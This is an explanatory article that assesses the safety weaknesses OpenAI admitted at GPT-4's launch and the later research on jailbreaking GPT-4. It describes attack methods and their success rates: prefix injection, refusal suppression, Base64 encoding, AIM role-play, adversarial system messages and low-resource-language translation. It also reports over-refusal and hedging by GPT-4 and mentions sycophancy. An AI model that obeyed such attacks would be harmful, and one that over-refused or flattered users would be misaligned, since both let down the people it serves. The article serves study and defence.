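# The weaknesses OpenAI admitted in GPT-4's safety training at launch, and how well they predicted later problems

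## What did OpenAI admit about GPT-4's safety training at launch?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Paying subscribers to the ChatGPT chatbot could use it, and software developers could join a waiting list for the API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It also said that after six months of work on the model's behaviour, OpenAI had its "best-ever results (though far from perfect)" on factuality, taking direction and staying within safety limits.

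In the documents that accompanied GPT-4's release, OpenAI conceded that people could still talk the model into giving forbidden answers, that it hedged, that users might trust it too much, and that training alone would not keep it safe. Some of these statements describe the released model, while others describe an earlier version that only testers used and are easily misread as being about the released one. Telling them apart requires knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

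### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word in documents. The text came from public sources such as the internet and from data OpenAI had licensed, and it included right and wrong solutions to maths problems and a wide range of ideologies. Before training, OpenAI used classifiers and word lists to flag documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text, and removed them. Pre-training produces a base model, which has most of the abilities of the finished product. However, its response to a question may be far from what the user wanted, and without a carefully written prompt it may not produce an answer at all.

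The second stage, fine-tuning, turned the base model into an assistant. The fullest account of it is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. Human trainers first wrote demonstrations of how the model should respond to given inputs, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same input from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict how the average rater would judge an answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted GPT-4 so that its answers earned higher predicted scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

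OpenAI built safety into RLHF through its instructions to raters. It told them to reward refusals for certain classes of request, and to reward suitable answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. This approach is weak because the reward model can learn only what the raters consistently express. OpenAI found that when the instructions were not specific enough, models trained with RLHF sometimes answered unsafe requests and sometimes refused harmless ones.

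OpenAI's main tool for repairing this was the rule-based reward model (RBRM). Despite the name it is a copy of GPT-4 working as a classifier, with no extra training for the task. It receives an answer, a rubric that a person has written, and optionally the prompt that led to the answer. It then sorts the answer into one of the rubric's categories, for example a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that is not a refusal. One rubric that OpenAI printed has options running from A to R, and it separates refusals that give reasons from refusals that give none. The category determines an extra reward. In outline, on the safety-related prompts, training pushed up the sum

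reward = (reward model's score) + w × (RBRM's grade)

where w is the weight of the rubric against the human preferences. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but OpenAI did write that it computed them so as to overcome "undesired preferences" of the reward model. In other words, the scores learned from human rankings sometimes favoured answers that the company's rules did not allow, and the rubric had to outvote them.

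GPT-4 earned reward for refusing prompts that clearly asked for something harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. To help it tell the two apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into "boundary prompts", which resembled the originals as closely as possible but asked for nothing disallowed. It then used rule-based reward models (RBRMs) to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Much of the other training material came from real user traffic, with users' consent, and the rest from testers, existing datasets and models. OpenAI also collected rankings from raters who were deliberately trying to get round the rules, so that the model would learn from attacks as well as plain requests.

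### The launch documents and the versions they describe

OpenAI made its admissions in three documents. The launch post is the shortest and most widely accessible. The technical report covers capabilities and benchmark results, with a few pages on risk. The system card covers safety at length, and OpenAI published it both separately and as part of the technical report. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *GPT-4* counted 98 pages in the report and 60 in the separate card, and found the duplication "pretty confusing".

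The system card mostly compares two models. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, while GPT-4-launch is the released version, with the safety training described above. OpenAI left out the base model because outside testers found it too hard to use. OpenAI warned in the card that "the risks of GPT-4" often refers to the behaviour of GPT-4-early, since that shows the risks with few safeguards in place. A sentence about "GPT-4" in the card may therefore describe a model that no customer ever used, and readers have to work out from the context which version it means.

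Much of the outside evidence in the system card also comes from models that were close to the released one but not identical to it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. They tested GPT-4-early and precursors of GPT-4-launch in rounds, as the company added safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, never had the final version. The card does not cover image inputs or custom fine-tuning by customers.

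The system card that OpenAI hosts today differs from the March 2023 text. One passage credits a software engineer with finding that GPT-4 treated requests in Morse code differently from requests in English. That passage mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released only in the autumn of 2023. The copy of the card in the technical report lacks this passage, as well as a sentence about internal adversarial tests of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before release. Readers who want to know what OpenAI admitted at launch should therefore compare the two versions. The admissions in the body of the card are worded the same in both, but a footnote on languages, discussed below, is less certain to date from launch.

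The launch post has also changed slightly. It now directs subscribers to chatgpt.com, an address that ChatGPT adopted in 2024. The sentence with "far from perfect" matches the wording that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on the day of the release.

### Jailbreaks and system messages

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. OpenAI openly admitted in all three documents that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4. In the launch post, it wrote that its measures made bad behaviour harder to elicit, but that "there still exist 'jailbreaks' to generate content which violate our usage guidelines". In the card's account of training, the company reported that learning from the raters' attacks made the model more robust but "does not fully solve the problem". It repeated the admission in the card's conclusion, writing that GPT-4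 "can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and exploits".

A figure in the card shows two successful attacks on GPT-4-launch, the version named in the caption. In one, the user sets up a role-play that asks for a second, contrary answer beside the normal one. In the other, a system message gives the model a hateful persona.

OpenAI also offered a reason why such attacks could work. It wrote that fine-tuning can modify the model's behavior, but that the pre-trained model's capabilities, including the capability to generate harmful content, "remain latent". This admission goes further than saying that jailbreaks exist. By OpenAI's account, safety training taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests but did not remove the knowledge needed to answer them, so an attacker who got past the refusals could still reach it.

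The system message received separate treatment. It is text placed before a conversation, usually by a developer, that sets how the model should behave: its tone, its role, the subjects it should keep to. An adversarial system message uses the same channel to make the model break its safety rules. OpenAI described the weakness at three different strengths:

- In the launch post, OpenAI called system messages "the easiest way to 'jailbreak' the current model".
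- In the label of the figure in the system card, OpenAI called the system message attack "one of the most effective methods of 'breaking' the model currently".
- In the text beside that figure, the company merely counted such messages among the exploits that "can circumvent some of the safety mitigations" in the released model.

These are three different claims. "Easiest" means that using system messages takes an attacker less effort than any other method. "One of the most effective" is about how often or how thoroughly an attack succeeds, and it allows for other methods that work equally well. The third wording doesn't compare system messages with other methods. A critic who wants to show that OpenAI was wrong will naturally pick the first wording, and a defender will pick the third, so anyone trying to assess the claim fairly has to keep track of which one they are testing.

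OpenAI's strongest wording appears in a parenthesis in the launch post's section on steerability, directly after the company invites developers to prescribe the model's style and task through the system message. OpenAI admitted the weakness in the same paragraph that promoted the feature. It gave little explanation beyond saying that the model's "adherence to the bounds is not perfect". In the system card, it added that it would update its models with lessons from real use, including adversarial system messages it detected as it gradually widened access.

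### Over-refusal and hedging

OpenAI admitted to both over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is harmless and allowed, and hedging, which means adding caveats, disclaimers or expressions of uncertainty to an answer. The difference between versions matters most for these two admissions.

OpenAI's admission about over-refusal concerns the earlier model. The system card states that GPT-4-early "also tends to become overly cautious in certain ways", namely refusing innocuous requests and hedging excessively. It then describes the RBRM, which was supposed to correct the problem. The technical report compares the two versions' answers to a question about where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version refused on the ground that cigarettes are harmful, while the later version disapproved of smoking and then listed places to buy them. OpenAI presented over-refusal as a problem it had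 found and reduced. It did not state plainly anywhere in the text of the three documents that the released model refused too much.

OpenAI made one narrow concession about over-caution in the released model, in the caption of a figure. The figure shows GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch responding to a user who wants jokes for the roast of a friend's boyfriend, a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair. The early model supplied demeaning jokes, while the launch model declined and offered something light-hearted instead. OpenAI commented that the examples show limitations in GPT-4-launch, and that "assuming offensiveness can itself be offensive". Many people, however, would be glad to see the model treat this request carefully.

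OpenAI admitted that the released version of GPT-4 hedged too much. In the system card's section on overreliance, it wrote that "GPT-4 still displays a tendency to hedge in its responses". The name "GPT-4" is ambiguous in the card, but "still" shows that this sentence is about the released version, because the preceding paragraph describes how OpenAI had refined the model's refusals, making them stricter for forbidden requests and looser for safe ones. OpenAI admitted that the early version both hedged and refused too much.

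In the section on bias, OpenAI reported that "some versions of the model" hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. It did not say which versions. The example shows why the company counted hedging itself as a possible harm, since a hedged answer to that question treats a settled right as open to debate.

### Overreliance

OpenAI defined overreliance as trusting and depending on the model so much that mistakes may go unnoticed and oversight becomes inadequate. Users might stop looking for errors because they trust the model, or use it in fields where they could not recognise an error. Over time, they might lose skills or fail to learn new ones. The company considered this risk greater with GPT-4 than with its predecessors because GPT-4 made false statements more convincingly, in an authoritative tone or alongside detailed, correct information.

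Two of the claims in this section are counterintuitive. The first is that hallucinations, which are false statements the model presents confidently, can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users who find the model right on subjects they know will trust it on subjects they don't, where its rarer errors go unchecked. The second is that hedging may make overreliance worse. OpenAI cited "some of our early studies", without giving their design or results, as suggesting that the model's apparent humility "may inadvertently foster overreliance". When a model hedges often, users can assume it hedges whenever it should. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 did not do so reliably, and that people might pay less attention to its caveats over time.

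Yet the same section lists OpenAI's existing safeguards against overreliance as documentation and "hedging language within the model". OpenAI did not resolve this conflict, and left much of the work of reducing overreliance to developers. It wrote that they should document the limits of their products, avoid suggesting that the model is human and remind users to evaluate its outputs critically.

In the launch post, OpenAI also listed reduced calibration among GPT-4's general limitations. A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported that the base model was highly calibrated but that "through our current post-training process, the calibration is reduced". The comparison used multiple-choice questions and treated the model's probabilities for the four options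 as its confidence. Post-training includes the safety training, so the process that made GPT-4 more useful and more careful in its manner also made its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, which is a problem in a product that people might trust too much.

Most of this section of the card describes GPT-4 as it was, but one sentence is about future models. OpenAI wrote that overreliance is "a failure mode that likely increases with model capability and reach", because mistakes become harder for an average person to detect while general trust grows. In a footnote elsewhere, it noted that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, can also worsen with scale.

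### Brittleness and the safeguards around the model

"Quite brittle" is probably the easiest phrase in the launch documents to misuse. In the card's account of training, OpenAI wrote that RLHF makes its models significantly safer, but that after this process "our models are still quite brittle" and sometimes behave in undesired ways. The next paragraph introduces the RBRM as the answer. The phrase thus describes OpenAI's models at an intermediate point in the account, after the human rankings and before the extra steps that distinguish GPT-4-launch, and is not OpenAI's verdict on the released GPT-4.

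OpenAI gave a milder assessment of the finished system in the system card's abstract. It said its mitigations and processes prevent certain kinds of misuse but are "limited" and remain "brittle in some cases". This assessment covers more than training, because the abstract lists policies and monitoring among the measures. It is also vaguer, since OpenAI did not identify the brittle cases or explain how to recognise them.

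Because safety training had these limits, OpenAI argued for safeguards around the model as well, such as usage policies, access limits, content classifiers, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that as the "risk per token" of AI systems rises, it will become critical for safety training to reach "extremely high degrees of reliability". Training fell short of that at launch, so techniques such as monitoring for abuse had to make up the difference. The system card's conclusion makes the same argument, but lists usage policies alongside monitoring.

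OpenAI also described a limit of training that does not depend on attackers: whether an output is acceptable often depends on where it appears. A threat to kill someone is out of place in a chatbot for children but may be acceptable in a novel. A refusal trained into the model applies to every product that uses it, so it cannot fit all of them equally well. Still, the company noted that safer model behaviour reduces the burden on monitoring. It regarded training and monitoring as complements and did not estimate how much either one caught.

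### Testing outside English

The last admission is in footnote 27 of the hosted card. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards and measurements were "tested primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view", and that most of the training data was also in English. It saw some evidence that the safeguards carry over to other languages, but said they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance" and expected them to produce errors as a result.

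OpenAI's example of an error was a false alarm, in which a safeguard might wrongly classify text as hateful in another cultural or linguistic setting. The note did not mention the opposite failure, in which a harmful request succeeds because it is written in a language the safety training hardly covered. That failure fits the same explanation, so a reader in 2023 could have inferred it, but it is less clear whether OpenAI should get credit for predicting it.

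In its launch post, OpenAI reported testing GPT-4's capabilities in 26 languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, using a translated benchmark of 14,000 multiple-choice questions. In 24 of those languages, GPT-4 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did in English. OpenAI therefore had broad evidence that GPT-4 was capable in many languages, but much less evidence that it was safe in them. The choice of outside testers did not help, since OpenAI said they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

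The footnote's date is uncertain. OpenAI may have added this note about language after first publishing the card, because from this point on the footnote numbers in the technical report's copy are one lower than in the hosted version. For example, a note about a test set of toxic text is number 28 in the report and 29 in the hosted version. Both copies include the remark about the testers' backgrounds, so OpenAI made some acknowledgement of the bias even if it added the footnote later.

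### What can still be tested

Outsiders can no longer check these admissions by testing GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613 and two later GPT-4 Turbo entries. Four days after that date, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the company had switched off the old GPT-4 versions. OpenAI defines shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API.

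Even before that, the name "GPT-4" referred to different models at different times. The launch model was gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI promised in the launch post to support only until 14 June 2023, while the plain name "gpt-4" would pass to newer versions as they appeared. An experiment on one of those successors, gpt-4-0613, is good evidence about GPT-4 as customers knew it for most of its life, but weaker evidence about the model to which the launch admissions applied. Any answer must now rely largely on experiments that researchers ran and published while the models were available, and each experiment has to be checked for the version it used.

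### When an admission counts as a forecast

Most of the admissions are in the present tense and describe GPT-4 as it was in March 2023. An admission also counts as a prediction about 2026 if the weakness persisted in later models, or if the cause OpenAI gave for it kept producing the same problem. Four questions help separate useful warnings from disclaimers.

The first is whether the admission was specific. If developers and researchers are told that the system message is the easiest way past the safety training, they know what to fix and what to measure. "Brittle in some cases" is less useful because it would fit almost any software.

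An admission should also be one that could have turned out false. The claim that jailbreaks exist barely meets this standard, because a single success confirms it and, with so many people trying, one was almost certain. The claim that hedging fosters overreliance meets it much better, because a researcher can show people answers with and without caveats and see whether the caveats make them check the answers more or less.

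OpenAI published no attack success rates for jailbreaks. This rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak is used, is the natural measure of how well a jailbreak works. The company did publish figures showing improvement over GPT-3.5. On a standard set of sentence openings, GPT-4 produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI claimed an 82% fall in answers to disallowed requests. The 82% figure is relative, so it does not show how many such requests GPT-4 still answered, and neither figure measures what a determined attacker could achieve.

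The last question is whether OpenAI explained why GPT-4's safety training could be bypassed. A correct explanation is more useful than a correct observation because it also applies to future models. If harmful capabilities stay latent under fine-tuning, every later model trained the same way should be open to some attack, even if the specific attacks used in 2023 stop working.

By their wording alone, before any later evidence, the admissions compare as follows.

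| Admission | Specific? | Could it have turned out false? | Size given? | Mechanism named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks still work | Partly; two kinds shown | Barely | No | Yes: capabilities stay latent |
| System messages are the easiest way in | Yes | Yes | A rank only | No |
| GPT-4-early refuses harmless requests | Partly | Yes | No | Yes: gaps in raters' instructions |
| Hedging may foster overreliance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: caution earns trust |
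| Overreliance grows with capability and reach | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: errors get harder to spot |
| Post-training reduces calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a chart | Only the training stage |
| Safeguards are brittle in some cases | No | Barely | No | No |
| Training needs policies and monitoring around it | Partly | With difficulty | No | Partly: harm depends on context |
| Safeguards are little tested outside English | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: mostly English data |

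OpenAI rarely said how large these weaknesses were, which limits how much credit it deserves for admitting any of them. The statement "jailbreaks still exist" is true whether one harmful request in ten thousand gets through or half of them do, although the two cases call for very different decisions about release.

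## Why could GPT-4 still be jailbroken, and how often?

Outsiders quickly confirmed that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4. The security company Adversa AI reported breaking the model within hours of its release (*GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack*, 15 March 2023). Adversa sells tests for this kind of weakness, so its post is better evidence of the timing than of how serious the weakness was. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, found a different method in under two days by hiding the forbidden request inside a programming task. According to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, his prompts produced hate speech and dangerous advice.

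Most older jailbreaks, however, no longer worked well. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. In *Report #4* of his newsletter, he described trying all of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on the site against GPT-4 around the time of its launch. Only seven still worked well, and he later told VentureBeat that the share was under 10%. Most of the others could still get GPT-4 to produce swear words or mildly offensive jokes, but it refused when Albert used them to ask for things like instructions for building a weapon.

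Albert thought this confirmed OpenAI's 82% figure, but OpenAI measured answers to disallowed requests, while he counted jailbreaks that still worked. His test was also informal, and he decided for himself what "worked well" meant.

He needed about a day to turn an idea inspired by Kumar into a new jailbreak that worked for many kinds of request. GPT-4's safety training had therefore made attacks harder, because someone had to invent a new prompt instead of copying one from a website, but everyone else could then copy the new prompt.

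### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is "competing objectives". Models like GPT-4 are trained to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

The conflict is visible in the mathematics of RLHF. Wei and colleagues pointed to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose methods GPT-4 builds. In outline, its training pushed up the sum

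objective = reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights. The reward includes the raters' preference for refusing harmful requests. The other two terms stop the model from drifting too far from what it was before and from forgetting how to write normal text. Safety is thus one consideration among several, and nothing in the sum makes a refusal absolute. If a prompt makes refusing costly enough by the other measures, the model may answer.

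In one family of attacks, which Wei and colleagues called prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cooperative phrase. They suggested that this works in two steps. First, the model writes the phrase, because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Then, because refusals hardly ever follow such a phrase in the text the model was trained on, the most likely continuation is the forbidden answer.

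Another type of jailbreak, refusal suppression, tells the model not to use the normal wording of a refusal. Following that instruction makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely, so the model starts to answer, and once it starts, it tends to continue. Role-play jailbreaks often combine both techniques with a long set of rules for a fictional character. Kumar had given Vice a similar explanation months earlier. He said that GPT-4 recognised and declined a direct request for hate speech, but that its training to be helpful led it to comply once it had begun working on his code.

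Wei and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by changing one part of an attack and keeping the rest. When they replaced the cooperative opening with a plain greeting, the attack's successes on GPT-4 fell from seven of 32 harmful requests (22%) to two (6%), close to the 3% that GPT-4 answered with no attack. When they reversed the rules about wording, so that the prompt invited apologies and caveats, successes fell from eight (25%) to none. These results support the explanation, but 32 requests are too few to measure the size of the effect.

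### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

The other cause is "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model picks up abilities that safety training never covered. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model is able to comply and may fail to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 probably learned to read it from examples on the internet, but the people who wrote and ranked refusals probably never saw a harmful request in that form. GPT-4 could therefore follow such a request but had no training in refusing it. The attack succeeded on 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the answer were encoded, 9% when only the request was encoded, and 6% when only the answer was.

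The same attack succeeded on just 3% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was no better at refusing, but it could not understand the encoding, so 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor relevant answers. GPT-4's greater capability therefore made it less safe against this attack. Wei and colleagues also tried a simple cipher that GPT-4 mostly failed to read, and warned that a successor might read it well enough to become vulnerable.

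OpenAI had explained that harmful capabilities stay latent in the model, where attackers can still reach them, but this left a gap that mismatched generalisation fills. It explains why refusals sometimes fail, and suggests looking for failures in unusual formats, rare languages and any skill that safety training missed. However, Wei and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's weights or training data, and acknowledged that they could confirm either of their proposed causes only indirectly.

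### How often the attacks worked

Wei and colleagues then tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful requests. They took 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, using every example of a harmful prompt from its evaluation of the model, and adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's tests. These requests were a hard test for the jailbreaks because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers labelled every response by hand as a refusal, a relevant answer or unclear.

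The strongest attack, which combined several simple ones, got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests. AIM, a popular jailbreak from Albert's website that casts the model as an amoral chatbot in a story, succeeded on 75%. Many simple attacks succeeded on between 10% and 50%. Evil Confidant, the top-rated jailbreak for GPT-3.5 on Albert's website just before the launch, failed on every request when typed as an ordinary message but did much better as a system message. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that the researchers counted together succeeded.

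The attacks might have worked on those particular requests by luck, so the researchers repeated the test with 317 others. They had GPT-4 write these and kept only the ones that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the responses. The best combination succeeded on 93% of the requests, give or take three points, and AIM on 86%. At least one of the three attacks tried on this set worked for 96%.

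These figures measure how often refusals failed, not how often an attacker got something useful. Wei and colleagues counted any relevant answer as a success and did not score its quality or accuracy, though they remarked that the answers often seemed informative. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for scoring jailbroken answers, found that existing evaluation methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgements. The 94% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of requests for which the attack produced real help.

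Two other groups tested jailbreaks that ordinary people had written. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts that were on Albert's website by late April 2023. They combined each with 40 questions that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, repeated every combination five times and judged the answers by hand. GPT-3.5 gave a prohibited answer in 87.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 74.6%. (One passage of the paper gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but the paper's own counts show that this figure belongs to GPT-3.5.)

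Even 74.6% overstates how often jailbreaks broke GPT-4's safeguards, because ten of the 40 questions concerned political campaigning and government decisions, which both models answered every time, with or without a jailbreak. Excluding those questions lowers the rates to about 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4. GPT-4 answered about 5% of the remaining questions without a jailbreak. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on content such as harassment and hate, where jailbreaks succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 45% on GPT-4.

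Albert found that a tenth of his jailbreaks worked, while Liu and colleagues, using the same website six weeks later, found that two thirds of their attempts succeeded. Part of the difference is probably due to how they counted. Albert asked whether a jailbreak could unlock the worst material, whereas Liu and colleagues counted each answer that broke a rule, including rules against things like unlicensed financial advice. The collection had also changed by then, and users had had time to add jailbreaks written for GPT-4.

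Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled the largest collection of jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording, then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on 390 questions. For GPT-4, they used the launch version, gpt-4-0314, so their results are some of the most direct evidence about the model that OpenAI's admissions described.

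On average the jailbreaks succeeded 69% of the time, and the best one 99.9%. Shen and colleagues used a stricter standard than Wei and colleagues, because they did not count answers that described a forbidden topic without answering the question. But GPT-4 answered 44% of the questions even without a jailbreak, mainly because the set included subjects it seldom refused to discuss, such as legal opinions and political lobbying. Jailbreaks made a bigger difference for questions about illegal activity, where GPT-4 answered 1% of direct questions and 54% of those accompanied by a jailbreak.

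Shen and colleagues did not find the advantage over GPT-3.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported, and both models averaged 69%. The choice of prompts may explain this. The 11 largest families consisted of jailbreaks that had spread widely, presumably because they worked, and some dated from months after the launch. The test is therefore a better measure of how GPT-4 withstood attackers with a year of shared experience than of how it withstood attackers in March.

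How often GPT-4 could be jailbroken depended heavily on who was trying. It nearly always refused direct requests for something clearly illegal. In most of these tests, a well-known jailbreak taken from the internet in 2023 worked more than half the time, and someone willing to try several of the best ones would almost certainly succeed.

### Languages other than English

OpenAI warned in its footnote on languages that it had tested its safeguards mainly in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested the safeguards in other languages, using gpt-4-0613, the version OpenAI released in June 2023. The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark into 12 languages, four of them "low-resource", meaning that little digital text exists in them.

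GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English. It complied with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The paper's headline figure of 79% counts an instruction as successful if any of those four languages worked, so it applies to an attacker who can try more than one language.

GPT-4 was much safer in languages with more digital text. It complied with 0.6% of the instructions in Italian, 2.3% in Ukrainian and 2.7% in Mandarin, although the rate reached 13% in Bengali. This fits OpenAI's remark that it saw some evidence of its safeguards carrying over to other languages, but its report gave readers no way to tell how well they worked in a particular language.

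The answers in low-resource languages were often poor. About two thirds of the responses in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, for instance because GPT-4 identified the language, translated the instruction or misunderstood it. When it complied, its answers were less detailed than those that AIM produced in English. The weakness still mattered because anyone could exploit it with a translation service, without having to write a clever prompt.

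GPT-4 was also less safe in other widely spoken languages than in English, at least under attack. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguished deliberate attacks from harmful questions asked without trying to trick the model. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the plain questions in English and between 2.5% and 5% in Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Under deliberate attack, the rate was 28% in English, 42% in Chinese, 44% in Italian and 47% in Thai. GPT-4 could therefore reliably refuse plain requests in a language such as Italian and still be easier to jailbreak in it than in English.

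OpenAI deserves credit for naming the area of weakness, and its explanation that most of the training data was in English matches the pattern. Yong and colleagues classed their finding as mismatched generalisation, though they stressed that they had shown how the safeguards failed, not why. But OpenAI's example was of false alarms, whereas the researchers found harmful requests getting through. A developer who had prepared only for false alarms would have missed those requests.

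### What OpenAI's updates changed

OpenAI changed GPT-4 after March 2023. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults.

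When Vice tried Kumar's prompts about a week after receiving them, GPT-4 no longer produced some of the harmful content. One answer still began by saying that people should shun atheists, but ended with a call for tolerance. GPT-4's answers can vary between attempts, so this alone would be weak evidence of a fix, but Kumar also found his attack less effective against minority groups than before. Albert had the impression that OpenAI usually did not patch individual jailbreaks quickly, and that most stopped working when it fine-tuned the model further or replaced it.

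Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) provide the best comparison over time in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. For the safety test, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. With the AIM jailbreak added, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 barely improved against AIM, which succeeded on all of the questions in March and 96% in June, and the share it answered without a jailbreak rose from 2% to 8%.

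Chen and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had added a stronger layer of safety to GPT-4. They could not see what the company had changed, and the model's behavior also changed in many other ways. Its responses to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it no longer explained its refusals. On a survey of 1,506 questions about public opinion, the share it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

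Chen and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to apologise or mention being an AI model when answering the sensitive questions, which resembles a mild form of refusal suppression. GPT-4 obeyed on 74% of the questions in March and 19% in June. If jailbreaks exploit a model's willingness to follow instructions, as the idea of competing objectives suggests, a model that follows such instructions less often should be harder to jailbreak. The researchers did not test this link, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4's safety and its obedience separately. If the link is real, some of the added safety came from making GPT-4 less likely to follow instructions, including harmless ones.

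A second, less exact comparison covers more attacks. Yong and colleagues tested four of the methods from Wei and colleagues' study on the June version of GPT-4.

| Attack on GPT-4, in English | Wei and colleagues, 32 requests | Yong and colleagues, June version, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1% |
| AIM role-play | 75% | 56% |
| Encoding in Base64 | 34% | 0.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 12% |
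| Prefix injection | 22% | 2.5% |

The two studies used different requests, so updates cannot explain all of the differences. But the fall for Base64 is so large that the choice of requests probably doesn't explain it. Yong and colleagues thought OpenAI might have added protection against these particular attacks. Wei and colleagues had told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publishing, so OpenAI had the chance to do so.

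AIM held up best. Chen and colleagues estimated that it succeeded 31% of the time against the June version, while Yong and colleagues put the figure at 56%. By either estimate, it still worked on a large share of requests three months after the launch, even though OpenAI could easily have found it as the most popular jailbreak on the best-known public website.

### Are jailbreaks inherent to this kind of training?

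Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks "may be inherent" to existing safety training methods, and that larger models would not remove them. In their view, competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so more data or a bigger model leaves the conflict in place. As evidence, they noted that the same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, even if particular prompts needed changes. They also argued that mismatched generalisation could get worse with size, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

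The drop in success rates between March and June shows that OpenAI evidently could make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak without abandoning RLHF. This doesn't contradict the argument that some attack will always work, because the drift studies measured how often known attacks worked. In Yong and colleagues' tests, the same June version that had become almost immune to Base64 complied with more than half of the instructions in Zulu. Both weaknesses seem to have the same cause, but fixing the first had not fixed the second.

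Wei and colleagues saw something similar in Claude v1.3. AIM, which had worked well on GPT-4, failed on all 32 requests, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Yet some other attack succeeded on each request. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside a role-play jailbreak, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the jailbreak's format rather than harmful content.

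The same pattern appears in Shen and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5. Between its June and November 2023 versions, the average success rate of their main jailbreaks fell from 67% to 10%. The November version also refused simple sums when they came with one of the old jailbreaks. Small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. The researchers measured this only on GPT-3.5, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4's protection was equally shallow, but it shows that a steep fall in the success of known prompts can overstate how much safer a model has become.

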